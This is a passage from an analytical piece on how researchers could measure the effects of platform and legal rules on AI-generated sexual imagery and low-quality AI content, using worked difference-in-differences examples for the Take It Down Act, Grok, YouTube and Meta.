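Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not test this duty either, because their data on three deepfake sites end in September 2025, eight months before it began. They found no evidence that the sites were taking images down.

Repeating the 2024 audit would be the most direct test. X's app now has a separate option for reports under the Act, so researchers could send the same pictures through all three channels. They could also use the copyright channel as the comparison group over time:

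effect of the Act = change in removals through the nudity channel − change in removals through the copyright channel

If X now removed 80% of pictures reported for nudity, up from none, and still removed every picture reported for copyright, the estimate would be 80 − 0 = 80 percentage points. However, copyright removals started at 100% and can only fall, so they would reveal a general decline in X's moderation but not a general improvement. Time to removal is a better outcome for this purpose because it was 20.3 hours in 2024 and could rise or fall.

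The 19 May start date may be wrong for other platforms. Meta's head of women's safety, for example, told Indicator that the company had already been complying for several months.

Auditors also have to check removals from more than one account. Harlan and colleagues examined the reporting process on seven platforms and described cases in which a platform hides a reported image only from the person who reported it. A researcher who checked only from the reporting account would wrongly record that image as removed.

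A high removal rate is not enough to show that the Act works. Techdirt mainly objects that the Act encourages platforms to remove first and investigate later, because it sets no penalty for false requests and gives people no right to appeal. A platform that deleted everything anyone reported would score 100% in an audit like Li and colleagues'. Researchers would also need to report some pictures that the Act does not cover, such as an invented woman in a bikini, and count how many the platform removes. If platform A removed 95% of the nude pictures and 90% of the bikini pictures, and platform B removed 85% and 10%, A would rank higher on speed and completeness but would hardly be distinguishing valid requests from invalid ones. The bikini test has a flaw, though, because a platform may remove sexualised pictures under its own rules.

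### Rules that stop an image from being made

A company that runs an image generator can refuse to produce a picture instead of removing it afterwards. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Engagement, and Compliance*, worked with a leading provider that had tightened its limits on sexual content, and used the change as a natural experiment with 88,427 users. Subscriptions fell significantly among people who had been seeking sexual images, relative to other users. Users who stayed complied with the new limits, and their requests remained as varied as before.

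The abstract does not give the size of the fall, and a relative fall need not mean that anyone cancelled. Suppose the subscription rate rises from 10% to 11% among users who sought sexual images, and from 10% to 14% among everyone else. Difference-in-differences gives

(11 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −3 percentage points

although more people subscribe in both groups. The comparison group may also have felt the new limits. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, such as a picture of a swimmer, and if that put off some ordinary users, the estimate is too small.

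The finding about variety covers only the people who stayed. If 30 of every 100 affected users left, data on the other 70 can show how people adapt to the limits but not what the 30 did next. Those who left may have given up or moved to an unrestricted model on their own computers. Subscriptions measure what the rule cost the provider, but the provider's own data can't show how the rule affected the number of sexual images in circulation, including those of real people.

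Grok, the chatbot that X's users can summon in a public thread, creates and publishes an image in one step, which shows how much the point of creation matters. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the 50,041 with a retrievable image made by Grok. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of a real person made on request. After human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500, or 3%. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

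The 3% figure measures prevalence in one period, not the effect of any rule. The data start after the wave of images that followed the launch of Grok's editing tool in December 2025, and end before the Take It Down Act's removal duty began in May. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the wave contained millions of images. Researchers could use the 3% as a "before" figure for the Act, but they would need to account for missing images. The team could not retrieve pictures from another 1,436 conversations, probably because users had deleted them or X had taken them down. If all of these were sexualised, the true share was about 5.7%. After May, faster removal could delete more images before anyone collected them, which would lower the measured share even if Grok made as many as before.

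### What the companies' figures leave out

The 16 mass-production channels that YouTube closed in January 2026 had 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Those views came before the closures, so they don't show whether viewers went on to watch similar videos elsewhere on YouTube, or whether other channels uploaded less for fear of being closed too. A researcher could look for deterrence among similar channels that YouTube left open, since the closed ones can no longer upload.

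Figures on demotion need particular care, because the company itself controls the outcome. LinkedIn, for example, introduced software in 2026 that recommends posts less often if it classes them as AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated content. Suppose a network with such a system announced that these posts get 40% fewer views than other posts. That could be true in the following case:

| Average views per post | Before demotion | After demotion |
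|---|---|---|
| Posts classed as low-quality AI | 700 | 600 |
| Other posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The demoted posts get 40% fewer views than the others, but demotion cut their views by only 100, or 14%. The rest of the gap exists because people were already less interested in them. The same "40%" could also come from comparing each demoted post with the views it would otherwise have got, which would be close to a real estimate of demotion's effect. Readers can't tell which it is unless the network describes the comparison it made. Neither figure would show whether people posted less AI slop or were happier with their feeds.

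Meta's December limits on unlabelled posts are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. According to Hutchinson, Facebook notifies creators when it limits their reach, and those who then add the label become eligible for recommendations again. Views may therefore recover within weeks because creators have added the label, which would be a sign that the rule had worked rather than failed.

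Loss of pay should affect how much people post more than how many views each post gets. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reviewed earlier work, mostly on other kinds of problem content, and concluded that cutting off income has been only a limited deterrent. Creators turned to smaller advertising networks, cryptocurrency and income from outside the platform.

Loss of pay works best on people who have no other income from their videos, and outsiders rarely know who they are. Suppose an AI-generated video costs $2 to make and earns $5 from YouTube's advertising and $1 from product links. Without the advertising money, the creator loses $1 per video and has reason to stop. If the links bring in $3, the creator still makes $1 and has reason to carry on. To study the effect of YouTube's tighter pay rules of July 2026, researchers could compare uploads by channels that earned money with those by similar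 channels still too small to qualify. Small channels that hoped to earn money later might also give up, and the comparison would then underestimate the effect.

### A study of Meta's limit on unlabelled posts

Meta's rule is the easiest of these to study well because it requires labels only on realistic AI-generated content. AI-generated cartoons appear on the same platform, under the same recommendation software, but do not need a label, so a study of Instagram could use them as a comparison group.

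| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Treated accounts | Accounts that posted realistic AI-generated images without labels between September and November 2026 |
| Comparison accounts | Accounts of similar size that posted AI-generated cartoons or fantasy art |
| Main outcome | Views per post one week after publication |
| Other outcomes | Posts per week, and the share of realistic AI-generated posts with a label |
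| Main threat | Interest in realistic AI images and in AI cartoons may change at different rates |

Researchers should define the treated group using posts from before December and keep every account in it, whatever the account does later. Studying only the accounts that Meta notified could mislead, because if Meta detects posts more often once they become popular, those accounts would probably lose views afterwards even without a penalty. Dropping accounts that began to label would be just as misleading, because it would leave only those that Meta had missed and those that refused to label.

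As with partly enforced labels, the result would average over posts Meta detected and posts it missed, so researchers would need a separate audit to find the effect on a demoted post.

The main threat to the estimate is that realistic images and cartoons could follow different trends, for instance if a new generator makes realistic images far more convincing in December while cartoons stay the same. The EU's marking deadline for older AI generators fell on the day the rule began, so it could also affect the estimate.

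Cartoon accounts have another weakness, because they compete with the treated accounts for the same viewers. When Instagram stops recommending one post, it recommends another in its place. If demoted posts made up a share s of what these viewers saw, all posts had the same average views, and the lost views spread evenly over the remaining posts, then

estimate = true effect ÷ (1 − s)

When s is 1%, the error is negligible. But if realistic images without labels made up 40% of what fans of AI art saw, a true loss of 20% would appear as 20% ÷ 0.6, or 33%. A second comparison group with a different audience, such as people who post their own landscape photographs, would reveal this error because those accounts would gain few of the lost views. An estimate close to 20% against them and 33% against the cartoon accounts would suggest that the cartoons had gained views that the realistic images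 lost.
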